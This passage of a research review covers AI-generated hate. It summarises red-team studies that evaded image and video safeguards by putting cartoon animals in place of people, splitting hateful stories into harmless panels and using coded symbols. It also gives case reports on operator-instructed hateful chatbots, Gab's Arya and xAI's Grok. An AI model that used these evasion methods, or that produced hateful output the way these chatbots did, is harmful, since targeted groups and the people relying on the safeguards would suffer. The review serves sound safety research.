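Its finding about stereotypes is more relevant. A face-analysis program classified 25.5% of the people in the violent images as Black, compared with 12.4% across all images. Such programs make mistakes about race, especially with generated faces, but those mistakes probably do not explain why the share was about twice as high in violent images. Stable Diffusion 3 was an exception and drew almost no Black people in scenes of gang violence. Since the prompts about violence did not mention race, the stereotype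 in the other models most likely came from the training data.

### Open-weight models with their filters off

Giakoumoglou and colleagues published a larger test of hateful requests in October 2026. They had a language model rewrite captions of real news photographs as descriptions of harmful pictures, each in one of five categories, including hate speech and harmful stereotypes. They then gave the original and rewritten captions to five open-weight image models. They switched off all external filters, as anyone running these models at home can, so the results apply to the models without filters.

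People rated 1,500 of the images, 50 from each model for each of the five harmful categories and for the original captions. At least four raters judged each image on a scale of none, mild, moderate and extreme. They found hate speech in 46.0% of the images generated from hate-speech requests (mild in 18.4%, moderate in 7.2% and extreme in 20.4%). Excluding mild cases, the figure is 27.6%. Only 2.0% of the images generated from the original captions contained hate speech, so the requests caused most of it.

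Requests for harmful stereotypes led to stereotyped images 43.6% of the time, and the raters also found hate speech in 34.1% of the images from those requests. Requests for gore succeeded far more often, with violence in 89.2% of the resulting images. One likely reason is that blood is recognisable anywhere in a picture, whereas a hateful scene usually needs specific people, symbols or words arranged in a certain way.

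The five models' rates differed widely. The table lists each model's rate with its score on ImageReward, a program that predicts how much people would like a picture and how well it matches the request.

| Model | Hate speech after hate-speech requests | ImageReward for those requests |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 70% | 0.88 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62% | 0.63 |
| Juggernaut-XL | 36% | 0.59 |
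| AbsoluteReality | 32% | 0.26 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 28% | 0.13 |

With 50 images per model, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so chance could explain the differences among the last three models but not the gap between them and the first two. Juggernaut-XL and AbsoluteReality are altered models that their makers advertise as able to produce sexual images, but they did not produce hateful images more often than the standard models.

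The five models rank in the same order in both columns. Five models are too few to prove anything, but the pattern suggests that, without safeguards, a model's skill at following requests determines how often it draws hateful images. If so, Stable Diffusion XL's low rate comes more from weak drawing ability than from any safeguard, and developers will lose that protection as their models improve.

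### How realistic the pictures look

A cartoon can convey hatred without looking real, but disinformation often depends on realism, because a fake photograph of a crime deceives people only if they think it is real. Giakoumoglou and colleagues therefore also asked their raters how easily each image could pass for a real one.

FLUX.1-dev produced the most convincing images. Raters called 63.3% of its safe images clearly realistic, but only 30.9% of its harmful ones. For Juggernaut-XL, the share fell from 20.8% to 11.1%. Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated hate speech most often, but raters called only 1.7% of its harmful images clearly realistic. About three-quarters of AbsoluteReality's images looked unrealistic, whether the request was safe or harmful. Only the drop for FLUX.1-dev was statistically significant.

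Judging by these results, FLUX.1-dev is more useful for making hateful disinformation, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 for hateful caricature. But the realism ratings cover every kind of harmful image, including gore and nudity, so the realism rate for hateful images alone could be higher or lower. Raters also agreed less about realism (0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about hate speech. Because they knew a model had made every picture, they were probably more suspicious than social media users would be.

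The harmful images may look less real because the scenes are implausible. The rewritten captions often described lurid events, and the raters were asked to consider both whether a scene could have happened and how well the model had drawn it. Someone trying to deceive would choose a more ordinary scene, so these ratings may understate what FLUX.1-dev can do.

### Hateful scenes with animals in place of people

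The models in that test had no filters, so it could not measure the safeguards of commercial services. AnimalFarm, a November 2026 study by Chu and colleagues, included several of these services. It tested whether image systems would draw a hateful scene when cartoon characters replaced the people. The characters were cats, rabbits, foxes, pigs and Labubu, a popular toy monster with a fairly human body.

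The scenes came from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board. Two researchers independently reviewed 792 pictures posted there in the first half of March 2026 and kept the 35 that both considered hateful and that conveyed their meaning through a scene rather than mainly through written words. They described each scene in English and Chinese, once for each character, which gave 350 requests for new pictures. For the editing task, they chose 30 hateful images of people from Wikimedia Commons, an online media library, and asked the systems to replace the people with each character. In a third task, they made the same request in a conversation and then asked for a change of pose.

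The researchers ran everything three times on up to eight systems. They report three ratios, using $Q$ for the number of scheduled queries, $G$ for the images that came back and $H$ for the images that raters judged hateful:

$$\frac{H}{Q} = \frac{G}{Q} \times \frac{H}{G}$$

The first ratio on the right, $G/Q$, is the share of queries for which the system returned a picture. The second, $H/G$, is the share of those pictures that were hateful. Their product is the share of all queries that produced a hateful picture.

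GPT Image 2, OpenAI's system, received 450 editing queries. It returned 336 pictures, and raters judged 306 of them hateful:

$$\frac{336}{450} \times \frac{306}{336} = 0.747 \times 0.911 = 0.680$$

68.0% of its editing queries produced a hateful image. Across all systems and tasks, 92.1% of the 14,250 queries produced an image, and 95.9% of those images were hateful, so 88.3% of all queries produced a hateful image.

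| System | New picture | Edited picture | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 66.6% | 68.0% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.6% | 79.8% | 78.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 97.2% | 84.0% | 81.1% |
| Seedream 5.0 | 98.7% | 87.3% | – |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | 98.7% | 88.0% | – |
| Qwen-Image | 99.3% | 87.6% | – |
| FLUX.2-dev | 94.0% | 80.0% | – |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 97.8% | – | – |

The table gives $H/Q$, with a dash where the researchers did not test the system on that task. They used slightly different versions of HunyuanImage, Qwen-Image and FLUX.2 for new and edited pictures.

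These percentages don't measure how often the systems produce hate in ordinary use. The researchers chose the scene in every query because it was hateful, so a system that drew what it was asked to draw would almost always produce hate. $H/G$ therefore mostly measures how faithfully a system follows instructions. Any effect of the safeguards is more likely to appear in $G/Q$, although a technical fault or a skipped follow-up request also lowers it.

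The study also covers few distinct cases. The 8,400 queries for new pictures are all based on 35 scenes, 16 of them about Black people and only four about Jews. Only one of the 30 pictures for editing appears to have been about Muslims. The study is therefore good evidence that these systems will draw such scenes, but it can't show which groups they protect best.

It also does not compare these requests with requests for the same scenes with human characters, so Chu and colleagues cannot tell how many more would have failed without the animal disguise. Gemini 2.5 Flash may sometimes produce hateful images without it. In about half of the edits requesting Labubu, the model drew human or human-like figures, and some of those pictures kept the hateful scene.

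### Results by character and language

GPT Image 2 returned pictures for 54.3% of requests for new scenes with pigs, compared with 67% to 74% for the other characters. The study does not identify the cause. Bigots have long used pigs to insult Jews and Muslims, so the system's safeguards may react to the animal itself.

The gap between languages was larger. GPT Image 2 returned a picture for 55.8% of English requests and 77.3% of Chinese ones, and raters judged all of these pictures hateful. No other system's rate differed between the two languages by more than 2.2 percentage points. The obvious explanation is that a safeguard works better in English, but the researchers couldn't confirm this because they could see only whether a picture came back.

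GPT Image 2 also seems to have been more permissive in conversation. Each conversation began with an edit of one of the 30 pictures that the researchers also used for single edits. They sent the second request only if the first had succeeded, so second requests cannot have produced more pictures than first requests. The system returned 81.8% of all the pictures scheduled in conversations, which means that at least 81.8% of the first requests worked, compared with 74.7% of the single edits. A difference in wording or interface may be responsible, so this needs a direct test.

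The raters' judgements seem fairly reliable, although one of the two measures of agreement looks poor. Pairs of raters agreed on 96.0% of the images, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was only 0.56:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the share of images on which the raters disagreed and $D_e$ is the share expected by chance. The raters called about 95.2% of the images hateful. If they had assigned labels randomly at that rate, they would have disagreed on $2 \times 0.952 \times 0.048 \approx 9.1\%$ of images. They actually disagreed on 4.0%, so alpha is $1 - 4.0/9.1 \approx 0.56$. When nearly every image is hateful, chance agreement is high and alpha is low even if raters make few mistakes.

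A more serious concern is that the raters had already seen the human version of each scene. They could label a picture hateful only if it contained recognisable hateful cues, but they knew what to look for. Someone who came across the same cartoon cat online might miss the insult.

### Harmless pictures that add up to a hateful story

*Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) studies hateful messages that appear only when pictures are read together, unlike those in AnimalFarm, where each picture contains the whole insult. Its example is two drawings from a 1936 Nazi children's book. In the first, a prosperous couple consults a thin Jewish lawyer. In the second, the couple is poor and the lawyer is fat and rich. Either drawing alone could illustrate an ordinary story, but a reader who sees both infers, without any text, that the lawyer grew rich by cheating his clients.

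A modern image system makes this kind of story easy to produce because it retains the conversation. A user can request one panel at a time, and the system keeps the same faces, clothes and setting. A safeguard that checks each request and each picture separately finds nothing wrong, because only the pictures together make the hateful claim, which appears when the last panel is finished.

For their test, Leng and colleagues collected 4,151 posts from the same 4chan board in the second half of March 2026. Two of them independently picked out posts that told a story in at least two steps and targeted a social group or vulnerable people. They excluded nine posts about the sexual exploitation of children, which left 55. Fifty were hateful stories about a group, and five were cruel distortions of children's tales, which fall outside most definitions of hate.

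The researchers rewrote each story as two to five requests, none of which openly asked for hateful content. They produced versions in English and Chinese and in three visual styles, and ran each version three times on each of five systems. If a system refused a panel, they sent the same request once more, as an ordinary user might. This made 990 attempts per system and 4,950 in all.

| System | Stories not completed | Completed stories judged hateful | Hateful stories per 100 attempts |
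|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 2.2% | 80.4% | 79 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 5.6% | 97.9% | 92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | 4.5% | 98.6% | 94 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 5.1% | 82.9% | 79 |
| GPT Image 2 | 6.2% | 99.0% | 93 |

A story counted as incomplete if any panel was missing, so individual panels failed less often than stories did. If every story had three panels and they failed independently of each other, GPT Image 2's 6.2% rate of incomplete stories would mean that about 2% of its panels failed.

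Gemini 2.5 and GPT Image 1.5 had lower rates of hateful stories than the newer systems, mainly because they were worse at writing Chinese. In English, 96.9% and 99.0% of their completed stories were hateful. In Chinese, the rates fell to 64.3% and 66.1%, because many stories depended on a sign or a speech bubble, which the systems filled with meaningless characters. The newer systems write Chinese properly, and their rates were close to 99% in both languages. As with Stable Diffusion XL, the lower rates reflected a failure to follow the request rather than greater safety.

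GPT Image 2 returned a picture for about two-thirds of the AnimalFarm requests for new scenes, but in the other study it completed 94% of the stories, each of which needed several pictures. This is the expected result if its safeguards check for hateful meaning in one request or picture at a time. The comparison is loose, because the two studies used different scenes and only Leng and colleagues allowed a second try.

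The stories also cast doubt on a simple explanation of the language gap. Chinese requests did not get through more often here, where GPT Image 2 completed 92% of the Chinese stories and 95% of the English ones. Its safeguards may recognise openly hateful descriptions better in English, an advantage that would disappear when the individual requests are harmless, but neither study tested this.

As in AnimalFarm, the raters had an advantage over ordinary viewers because they had read definitions and examples of this kind of story. A person who sees three panels in passing may not make the connection. The test also covers only stories with at most five panels, all written by one research team.

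### Video generators

ADL's *Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic, Hateful and Violent Outputs* reports an audit of four video generators between 11 August and 6 October 2025. Analysts wrote 50 requests that drew on antisemitic myths, Holocaust denial, extremist symbols, white-supremacist slogans and references to mass shooters. Some requests were explicit and others used coded language.

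| Tool | Requests refused, out of 50 | Requests that produced a video |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Sora 2 | 30 | 40% |
| Google's Veo 3 | 10 | 80% |
| Hedra's Character-3 | 2 | 96% |
| OpenAI's Sora 1 | 0 | 100% |

These percentages correspond to $G/Q$ in Chu and colleagues' notation. ADL did not publish an equivalent of $H/G$. It notes that some videos matched the requests more closely than others, so for some tools the share of requests that led to a hateful video must be somewhat lower than these percentages. Several requests concerned violence or school shooters rather than a protected group.

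OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, during the audit. Its large improvement over Sora 1 is probably real, but ADL had tested Sora earlier that year and shared some of its requests with OpenAI, and Sora 2 refused several of those. Part of the improvement may therefore come from requests the company had already seen. Testing Sora 2 with new requests of the same kind would show how far the improvement extends.

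The tools did not reliably refuse even obviously hateful requests. Three of the four made a video based on the blood libel, the medieval lie that Jews consume blood in rituals, although the request described the image explicitly. Only Sora 2 refused. All four made a video alluding to the conspiracy theory that Jews control the weather. ADL argues that basic testing on well-known antisemitic stereotypes should have caught the blood libel video.

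Speech can also make a video hateful. Sora 1 produced silent clips, while Veo 3 and Sora 2 could add speech. According to OpenAI, as reported in The Algemeiner's *Antisemitic AI-Generated Videos Flood OpenAI’s New Sora 2 App*, Sora 2 checked the request, several frames of the finished video and a transcript of the audio. These checks can catch a slur in the speech or a swastika in a frame. The system would also have to check the frames and transcript together to catch a harmless sentence that becomes hateful because of who says it and where.

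JNS's *Despite safeguards, AI video tools produce Jew-hatred, violent content, ADL says* reported that Hedra responded to the audit by saying it bans users who try to get round its safeguards and works with outside moderation companies. Banning a user helps only after somebody has noticed the video, and Hedra's tool had refused only two of ADL's 50 requests.

The audit mainly describes the tools people could use in 2025. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would scrap Sora, the tool that did best in the test (Field, 2026, *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*). The results for the other tools describe versions from more than a year ago.

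### Why pictures are harder to police than words

In a hateful sentence, the writer usually names the target and says something about it. A picture can convey the same message through a combination of a face, clothing, an object and a background, each of which also appears in many innocent pictures. A filter that scores each part separately and adds up the scores cannot reliably distinguish hateful combinations from innocent ones, however carefully its designers set the scores.

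Suppose that object 1 is an insulting stereotype beside a member of group A and means nothing beside a member of group B, while object 2 is the reverse. Each part has a score $s$, and the filter blocks a picture when the total exceeds a limit $t$. It should block A with 1 and B with 2, and allow the other two pairs. But the totals are tied together:

$$(s_A + s_1) + (s_B + s_2) = (s_A + s_2) + (s_B + s_1)$$

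Blocking both hateful pictures requires the left side to be greater than $2t$, and allowing both harmless ones requires the right side to be at most $2t$. The two sides are equal, so no choice of scores works. This limit applies to any list of blocked words and objects. A neural network can avoid it, but only if it has learned which particular combinations matter.

Coded symbols are hard for a different reason, because their meaning isn't in the picture. One of ADL's requests was for a video of a child whose shirt shows a number that is also the name of a network known for exploiting children and glorifying violence. All four tools made the video, and Sora 2 added an unrequested line in which the child calls the number lucky. Evidently nothing in the system connected the number with the network. A company can add a known code to its filters, but the people who use the code can adopt a new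 one, and blocking an ordinary number everywhere would stop many harmless pictures.

Historical allusions combine both difficulties. ADL based one request on the murder of 51 worshippers at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019. The request used a friendly greeting that one of the victims reportedly gave the gunman. No filter could sensibly ban the greeting, because it is harmless in itself. Its meaning in the video depends on the setting and on knowing about that moment in the attack. Sora 2 refused the request. Its safeguards may have caught the allusion, or the armed man in the scene may have been enough to trigger them.

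Even people disagree when the cues are indirect, so a developer who trains a filter on their labels for such images also trains it on their disagreements. Chu and colleagues' raters often disagreed about a choice of colours or an animal's clothing, but seldom about a noose or a slave market. Giakoumoglou and colleagues' raters split over a picture of a rally with British flags, because a flag is not hateful in itself and they differed over whether the crowd suggested hostility to outsiders.

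Image models often misspell or distort the writing in their pictures. A person can still recognise a slur with a wrong letter, but Giakoumoglou and colleagues suggest that such errors may hide part of the meaning from programs that read and check the words.

These difficulties are smaller when the checker can see everything that contributes to the meaning. Leng and colleagues placed a language model between the user and the image system and had it read all the requests in a conversation before each new panel. The checker stopped 97.3% of the hateful stories before they were complete. The researchers had also written a harmless counterpart to each story, with similar people, places and events, and the checker wrongly stopped two of these 110. When the user supplied the first picture instead of describing it, the checker stopped 92.6% of the hateful stories and none of the harmless ones.

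Only the company that runs the image system has that record of the conversation. A social network receives the finished panels without the requests. From the panels alone, Leng and colleagues' best method found 80.2% of the hateful stories by having a model describe the whole story in words and then judge the description. If a user posts the panels one at a time, the network would first have to recognise that they belong together.

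## Case reports: Tay, Gab AI and Grok

Case reports are the main evidence on how operators' instructions lead to hateful output. Their weak point is usually the stated cause, because often only the company that ran the system can check it.

The oldest well-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Users of 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board bombarded it with abuse, and within hours it was posting slurs and Holocaust denial. *Navigating Far-Right Extremism in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Koblentz-Stenzler, 2024) recounts that Microsoft took it offline within 16 hours. The company said a coordinated attack had exploited a weakness it had overlooked but, as PCWorld noted, did not explain how the attack worked. Many people believe that users told Tay to repeat phrases, which it then added to its own vocabulary. Repetition alone would account for many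 of the posts, so the popular view that Tay learned hatred from its users is partly guesswork.

### Gab AI and its instructions

Some on the far right concluded from Tay that any sufficiently advanced AI becomes a white supremacist unless its makers censor it. Andrew Torba, founder of the social network Gab, has promoted this idea. In January 2024 his company launched Gab AI, a collection of chatbots with different characters. When WIRED examined it a few weeks later, users could build their own character or choose from 91 others, including Adolf Hitler, Donald Trump and Ted Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber.

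The Hitler character denied the Holocaust, as did a character called Tay, which Gab described only as "sassy and offensive". The default chatbot, Arya, listed its instructions in response to requests designed to reveal them. According to this list, Gab had told it to believe that accounts of the Holocaust are exaggerated, that climate change is a scam and that the 2020 US election was rigged. Gab had also told it to treat the "great replacement", a conspiracy theory about immigrants displacing white populations, as real.

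A chatbot asked for its instructions may invent them, so the list alone is not proof. But Arya's answers to ordinary questions about the election and the climate matched the list. Torba did not deny the charge of deliberate distortion. He told WIRED that his platform allows views that dispute mainstream accounts, and presented this as a selling point.

It is less clear whether Gab also fine-tuned a model. WIRED could not establish which language model the company used. *Gab AI* (2025), an article by FCAS, a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, describes the model as trained on Gab posts but acknowledges that there is no public information about its training.

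Gab also made left-leaning characters, and two of them denounced Torba and his network as extremist. If one model was behind all the characters, its training had not fixed its opinions, and each character's instructions must have largely shaped the views it expressed. The Tay character is harder to explain this way, because a character can be sassy and offensive without denying the Holocaust. Either Gab gave it further instructions that users could not see, or the model was already inclined to produce such claims. Gab's use of instructions is therefore well supported, while fine-tuning is possible but unproven.

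Writing instructions for a competent model is also easier than training one on extremist posts, and it produces fluent replies immediately. At about the same time, the owner of 8kun, another extremist forum, was having an AI trained on the forum's posts, and WIRED found the AI's published replies practically incoherent.

On 12 July 2025 Gab began letting users of X get a reply from Arya by tagging it in a post. Within a few weeks Arya had written more than 56,000 replies, by FCAS's count, and they had drawn over nine million views, or about 160 each. FCAS found that about a quarter of Arya's posts concerned antisemitism, Jewish culture or Israel, but this figure doesn't measure how many were hateful. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's later test, in which most of Arya's replies were high-risk, is a better guide to that.

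Gab opened Arya to X users four days after Grok, the chatbot built into X, praised Hitler. Torba wrote to Gab's users that the principle behind Grok's brief episode was a "foundational feature" of Arya, whereas the company behind Grok called it a mistake.

### Grok's replies about "white genocide"

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok in November 2023. X users can tag it in a post to ask a question, and it replies in public. Its instructions had already caused trouble in February 2025, when users discovered one to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer said that an employee had added it in the belief that it would help, as Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*

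In May 2025 Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, animals or taxes. No evidence supports the claim that South Africa organises killings of white farmers. Grok did not always endorse the claim; its reply about baseball called it "highly debated" and added that South African courts had rejected it.

On 15 May xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, which had directed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. The Independent quotes a reply in which Grok wrote that it was "instructed to accept as real" the claim of genocide. A chatbot's description of its own instructions is weak evidence, but xAI's account is also supported by the fact that neither the users' questions nor the posts around them had anything to do with South Africa. The subject therefore almost certainly came from something the operator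 had added. xAI did not say who made the change or why.

In the same month, Grok wrote that it was sceptical of the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust because people can manipulate numbers for political ends. This is hateful disinformation, even though Grok added that the scale of the genocide was undeniable. An instruction about South Africa would not obviously produce it. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) mentions another instruction from about that time, not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. That instruction is more likely to have contributed, but nobody outside xAI has tested the connection.

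After these incidents xAI began to publish Grok's system prompts and promised that employees would no longer be able to change them without review.

### The events of 8 July 2025

Over the weekend of 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. On Tuesday 8 July, the chatbot commented on posts in which a troll account with a Jewish surname had insulted children killed in floods in Texas. Grok linked the surname to an antisemitic meme. When a user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with the problem, it named Hitler, and it later described the methods of the Holocaust approvingly. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game character.

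Grok had wrongly identified a woman in a video as the account's owner. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traced what appears to be the same video to a 2021 TikTok post. Meanwhile, neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust. By that afternoon, Grok had stopped answering in text.

Musk first said on 9 July that Grok had been too compliant with users. Two days later xAI gave a fuller explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. The company said an update to code upstream of the chatbot had restored old instructions and made Grok echo the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. Reporters had pointed instead to a change in the system prompt that xAI published.

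| | Published system prompt | Old instructions, by xAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 or 7 July | 7 July, about 11 p.m. Pacific time |
| Content | Assume that opinions in the media are biased; do not avoid politically incorrect claims that are well substantiated | Be blunt and do not fear giving offence; reflect the tone of the post; reply like a human and keep it engaging |
| End | xAI removed the line on politically incorrect claims on 8 July | About 16 hours after the start |
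| Who could check it | Anyone | Only xAI |

The times in xAI's account fit the public record. Sixteen hours after 11 p.m. in California is 6 p.m. Eastern time the next day, about when Czopek says Grok disavowed its posts. The order of events also partly supports xAI's account. On the morning of 8 July, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported complaints about the new published prompt, but they concerned a conservative slant, such as an answer that electing more Democrats would do harm. The praise of Hitler came after the code change, but also after the troll account's posts, so the timing does not show how much was due to the instructions and how much to the provocation.

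xAI said that it had found the harmful lines through "ablations and experiments". In an ablation, engineers remove one part of a system at a time and observe whether the problem disappears. This is the right kind of test, but xAI named only the lines and published no results. Outsiders do not know how many posts it tried or how much each line contributed.

The emergency removal of the line on politically incorrect claims does not prove that the line caused the outburst. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, a version of it soon returned with an added demand for empirical evidence. Engadget reports that Grok, once back online, rejected users' calls for the return of "MechaHitler". The line was therefore probably not enough to cause the outburst by itself. It could still have made the old instructions more dangerous, since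 both the line and those instructions encouraged Grok to treat offence as a sign of honesty.

If xAI's account is correct, Grok received instructions beyond those in the prompt that xAI had published since May. Outsiders could inspect that prompt and still miss the most important instructions.

### How instructions, posts and requests combine

When someone tags Grok in a conversation on X, the model receives the operator's instructions, the surrounding posts, any search results and the user's request as one long text, and all of it affects the reply.

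A model can praise Hitler without being instructed to. According to xAI, Grok's instructions on 8 July were to match the tone of the conversation. The earlier posts were hostile, and the request was often a leading question. Together, these made a hateful reply a natural continuation, even though the instructions did not mention Jews.

Grok's replies also became part of the conversation, so a hateful reply made the next one more likely. CBS News reported that Grok sometimes admitted it had identified the wrong person and then resumed its antisemitic comments about her in the same conversation. This may be because the admission was one short passage in a text that was otherwise still hostile.

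A model can pick up an earlier model's failure through web search results. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, and users soon found that it gave its surname as "MechaHitler". The model had no surname, so it searched the web and found the meme about its predecessor, according to an xAI statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2025). No one had given it a hateful instruction or request, and it did not need to have learned the name in training.

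xAI changed the instructions so that Grok would not rely on outside sources about its own identity. It later extended the rule to cover cases in which a user explicitly asks for a search. This prevents one particular failure. A chatbot that searches the web will still meet hateful pages on other subjects, and its operator cannot write a rule for each.

### Whether the underlying model played a part

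xAI blamed the system prompt and not the language model underneath it, The Decoder reports. Its ablations could not establish that. They varied the instructions and left the model's learned parameters alone, so they could show that the instructions mattered in Grok but not that another model would have reacted as strongly.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a set of instructions multiplies the odds of a hateful reply by 50. The rate of hateful replies would rise to about 0.5% in a model that starts at odds of 1 to 10,000, and to 33% in one that starts at 1 to 100. Removing the instructions would eliminate most of the hateful replies in both models, and engineers who studied only the second might conclude the instructions were the whole cause.

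Circumstantial evidence suggests that Grok was easier to push towards hateful output than some of its rivals. An expert told Czopek that xAI trained it partly on posts from X, which contain plenty of conspiracy theories. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a non-profit that explains AI risks, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that Grok had always leaned further right than other chatbots. In June 2025 Musk asked X users for "politically incorrect" facts to use in training, and many replied with falsehoods, but there is no public evidence that the model running on 8 July was trained on them. The Decoder notes that xAI has disclosed little about Grok's training data or how it shaped the model's behaviour.

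The companion chatbots that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue set up to be "edgy" still produced far less extreme material than Arya, so asking a chatbot to be provocative evidently does not have the same effect on every system. This is only a hint about Grok, because the analysts' settings were not xAI's instructions and the companions may have had filters.

A change of instructions easily explains why the outburst started and stopped within a day. Emergent misalignment after narrow fine-tuning is a weaker explanation, because that timing is hard to account for by training unless xAI had also swapped the model.

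xAI has itself treated the model as part of the problem in a related case. Grok 4 tended to search for Musk's opinions before answering contentious questions, and the company said that it meant to correct this in the model as well as in the prompt.

A direct test would give several models the instructions xAI blamed, along with the same conversations from X, and compare how often each model wrote something hateful. It would also run each model without the instructions as a baseline. No one has published such a test of the July 2025 Grok model, so the claim that the model played no part remains unproven.

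### What xAI and the authorities have done since

xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and said on 8 July that it had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". The last measure is a check on results, which implies that Grok had no such check before or that the existing one had failed. The Anti-Defamation League's tests from August to October 2025 still ranked Grok last of six models at recognising and rebutting antisemitism.

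In November 2025 the French government took action over posts in which Grok questioned the use of gas chambers at Auschwitz, as PBS reported. One widely shared post described the gas chambers as built for disinfection, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. *Elon Musk faces criminal probe in France* (Davies, 2026) reports that a later Grok post called the earlier one wrong and cited evidence that the Nazis had murdered more than a million people at Auschwitz. Neither Davies nor DW, which also covered the post, gives a technical cause, so this case shows much less about how the failure happened than the May and July cases do.

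Holocaust denial is a crime in France. Paris prosecutors began investigating X over its algorithms in January 2025 and later widened the inquiry to include Grok's posts and the sexual images it made of real people. They searched X's offices in February 2026 and summoned Musk for an interview on 20 April, but he did not attend. He has called the investigation politically motivated. CP24's *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over allegations of child abuse images* (2026) mentions a report that US justice officials had refused to help the French.

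On 7 May 2026 investigating judges took charge of the case. The prosecutor asked them to place Musk, former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026). The suspected offences include complicity in denying crimes against humanity. In late August the head of the prosecutors' cybercrime section was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, in a forthcoming book described in Noude's *Elon Musk* (2026).

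In September 2025 the European Commission separately asked X for information about Grok, including its antisemitic posts from the middle of that year. It fined X €120 million in December, but for deceptive design, poor transparency about advertising and insufficient data access for researchers, IT-Online reports. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a formal investigation in January into whether X had properly assessed Grok's risks before adding it to the platform. The announcement concentrates on sexual images and does not mention antisemitism, though its wording about illegal content is broad enough to cover illegal hate speech.

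A Turkish court acted fastest, ordering restrictions on Grok on 9 July 2025. It did so because Grok had produced vulgar insults about President Erdoğan and others, according to Value the Markets' *Musk's AI company scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. Insults to a head of state are hateful output only if they attack him for belonging to a group.

The U.S. response to the hateful text has come mainly in letters. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that more than a dozen lawmakers from both parties wrote to Musk in July 2025. The *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) asked how the company tested Grok before release and whether it limited antisemitic content in the training data. Outsiders would need this information to judge the model's role. Jewish Insider reported that a group of Jewish House Democrats separately objected to the Pentagon's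 plan to use a version of Grok.

Oregon and Virginia filed lawsuits on 23 November 2026 over sexual images, not hateful text, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). By then xAI had become part of Musk's company SpaceX, under the name SpaceX Super Intelligence.

### Why these cases do not give a rate

A case report, like a single example in an audit, shows that a failure is possible but not how often it happens. When the operator's instructions are known, it can also show how the failure happened, as with Arya's list or the lines that xAI identified.

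Counting reported cases does not show how often a chatbot produces hateful output, because people share the worst replies and ignore the dull ones. Grok also answers in public, so its failures are easier to notice than those of a chatbot that talks to each user in private. A count of scandals would make Grok look worse than a private chatbot with the same rate of hateful output.

No usable figure exists for the share of Grok's replies that were hateful, even for the 16 hours in July. FCAS reports that users tagged Grok in more than 44 million posts between the feature's launch in March 2025 and that summer. If the tags were spread evenly over about five months, roughly 200,000 fell within those 16 hours. News reports quote only a handful of the replies, and many hateful ones have since disappeared from X. xAI is best placed to calculate the share from its own records, but it would have to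 include the replies it deleted.

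## Studies of hateful AI content in circulation

Grok posts its replies under its own name, so everyone can see which system wrote them. But most hateful AI content reaches social networks when someone makes a picture, song or video with one tool and posts it somewhere else. Since 2023, researchers and journalists have collected such posts to learn what people make, whom they target and how many views the posts get.

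### Early reports from 4chan

Around the start of October 2023, Microsoft switched its free Bing Image Creator to OpenAI's DALL·E 3. The investigative journalism group Bellingcat reported in *The Folly of DALL-E* (2023) that users of 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board were already using it to make antisemitic caricatures. Bellingcat tried some requests on Bing Image Creator, Midjourney, Leonardo AI and Stable Diffusion. Bing Image Creator followed complicated descriptions better than the other three and drew explicit Nazi symbols more often. Giakoumoglou and colleagues later found a similar pattern in open-weight models.

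Bellingcat found 254 posts on the board since 1 October that included the tool's web address. This count excludes pictures that users posted without the address and may include complaints about refusals. It is also a tiny share of the board's total traffic.

In *Say it's only fictional*, Molas and Lopes (2024) studied how far-right communities talk about AI. They searched dozens of groups and threads on 4chan, Telegram, X and Reddit for posts from late 2023 to summer 2024, and kept 337 messages, comments and images. Users taught each other how to get what they wanted from the tools. They used AI, or hoped to, for propaganda in text, music, pictures and video, and for networking and raising money. The sample mixes what people had done with what they wished they could do. The search terms were "AI" and "artificial intelligence", so the study can miss people who posted AI-generated content without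 mentioning the technology.

Gaba and De Cristofaro (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces*, came closer to a rate because they did not start by looking for hate. They gathered 900 images from April to July 2024, ran an automatic detector to find the AI-generated ones, and found 66 different pictures. Nineteen contained racist elements, 19 were antisemitic and six used Nazi imagery. A picture can fall into more than one group, so the share with at least one of the three is between 29% and 67%. However, only about 100 of the 900 images came directly from the 4chan board, from threads devoted to "memetic warfare". More than 800 came from an X account that reposts material from the board, so the result mostly describes what the owner of that account chose to share.

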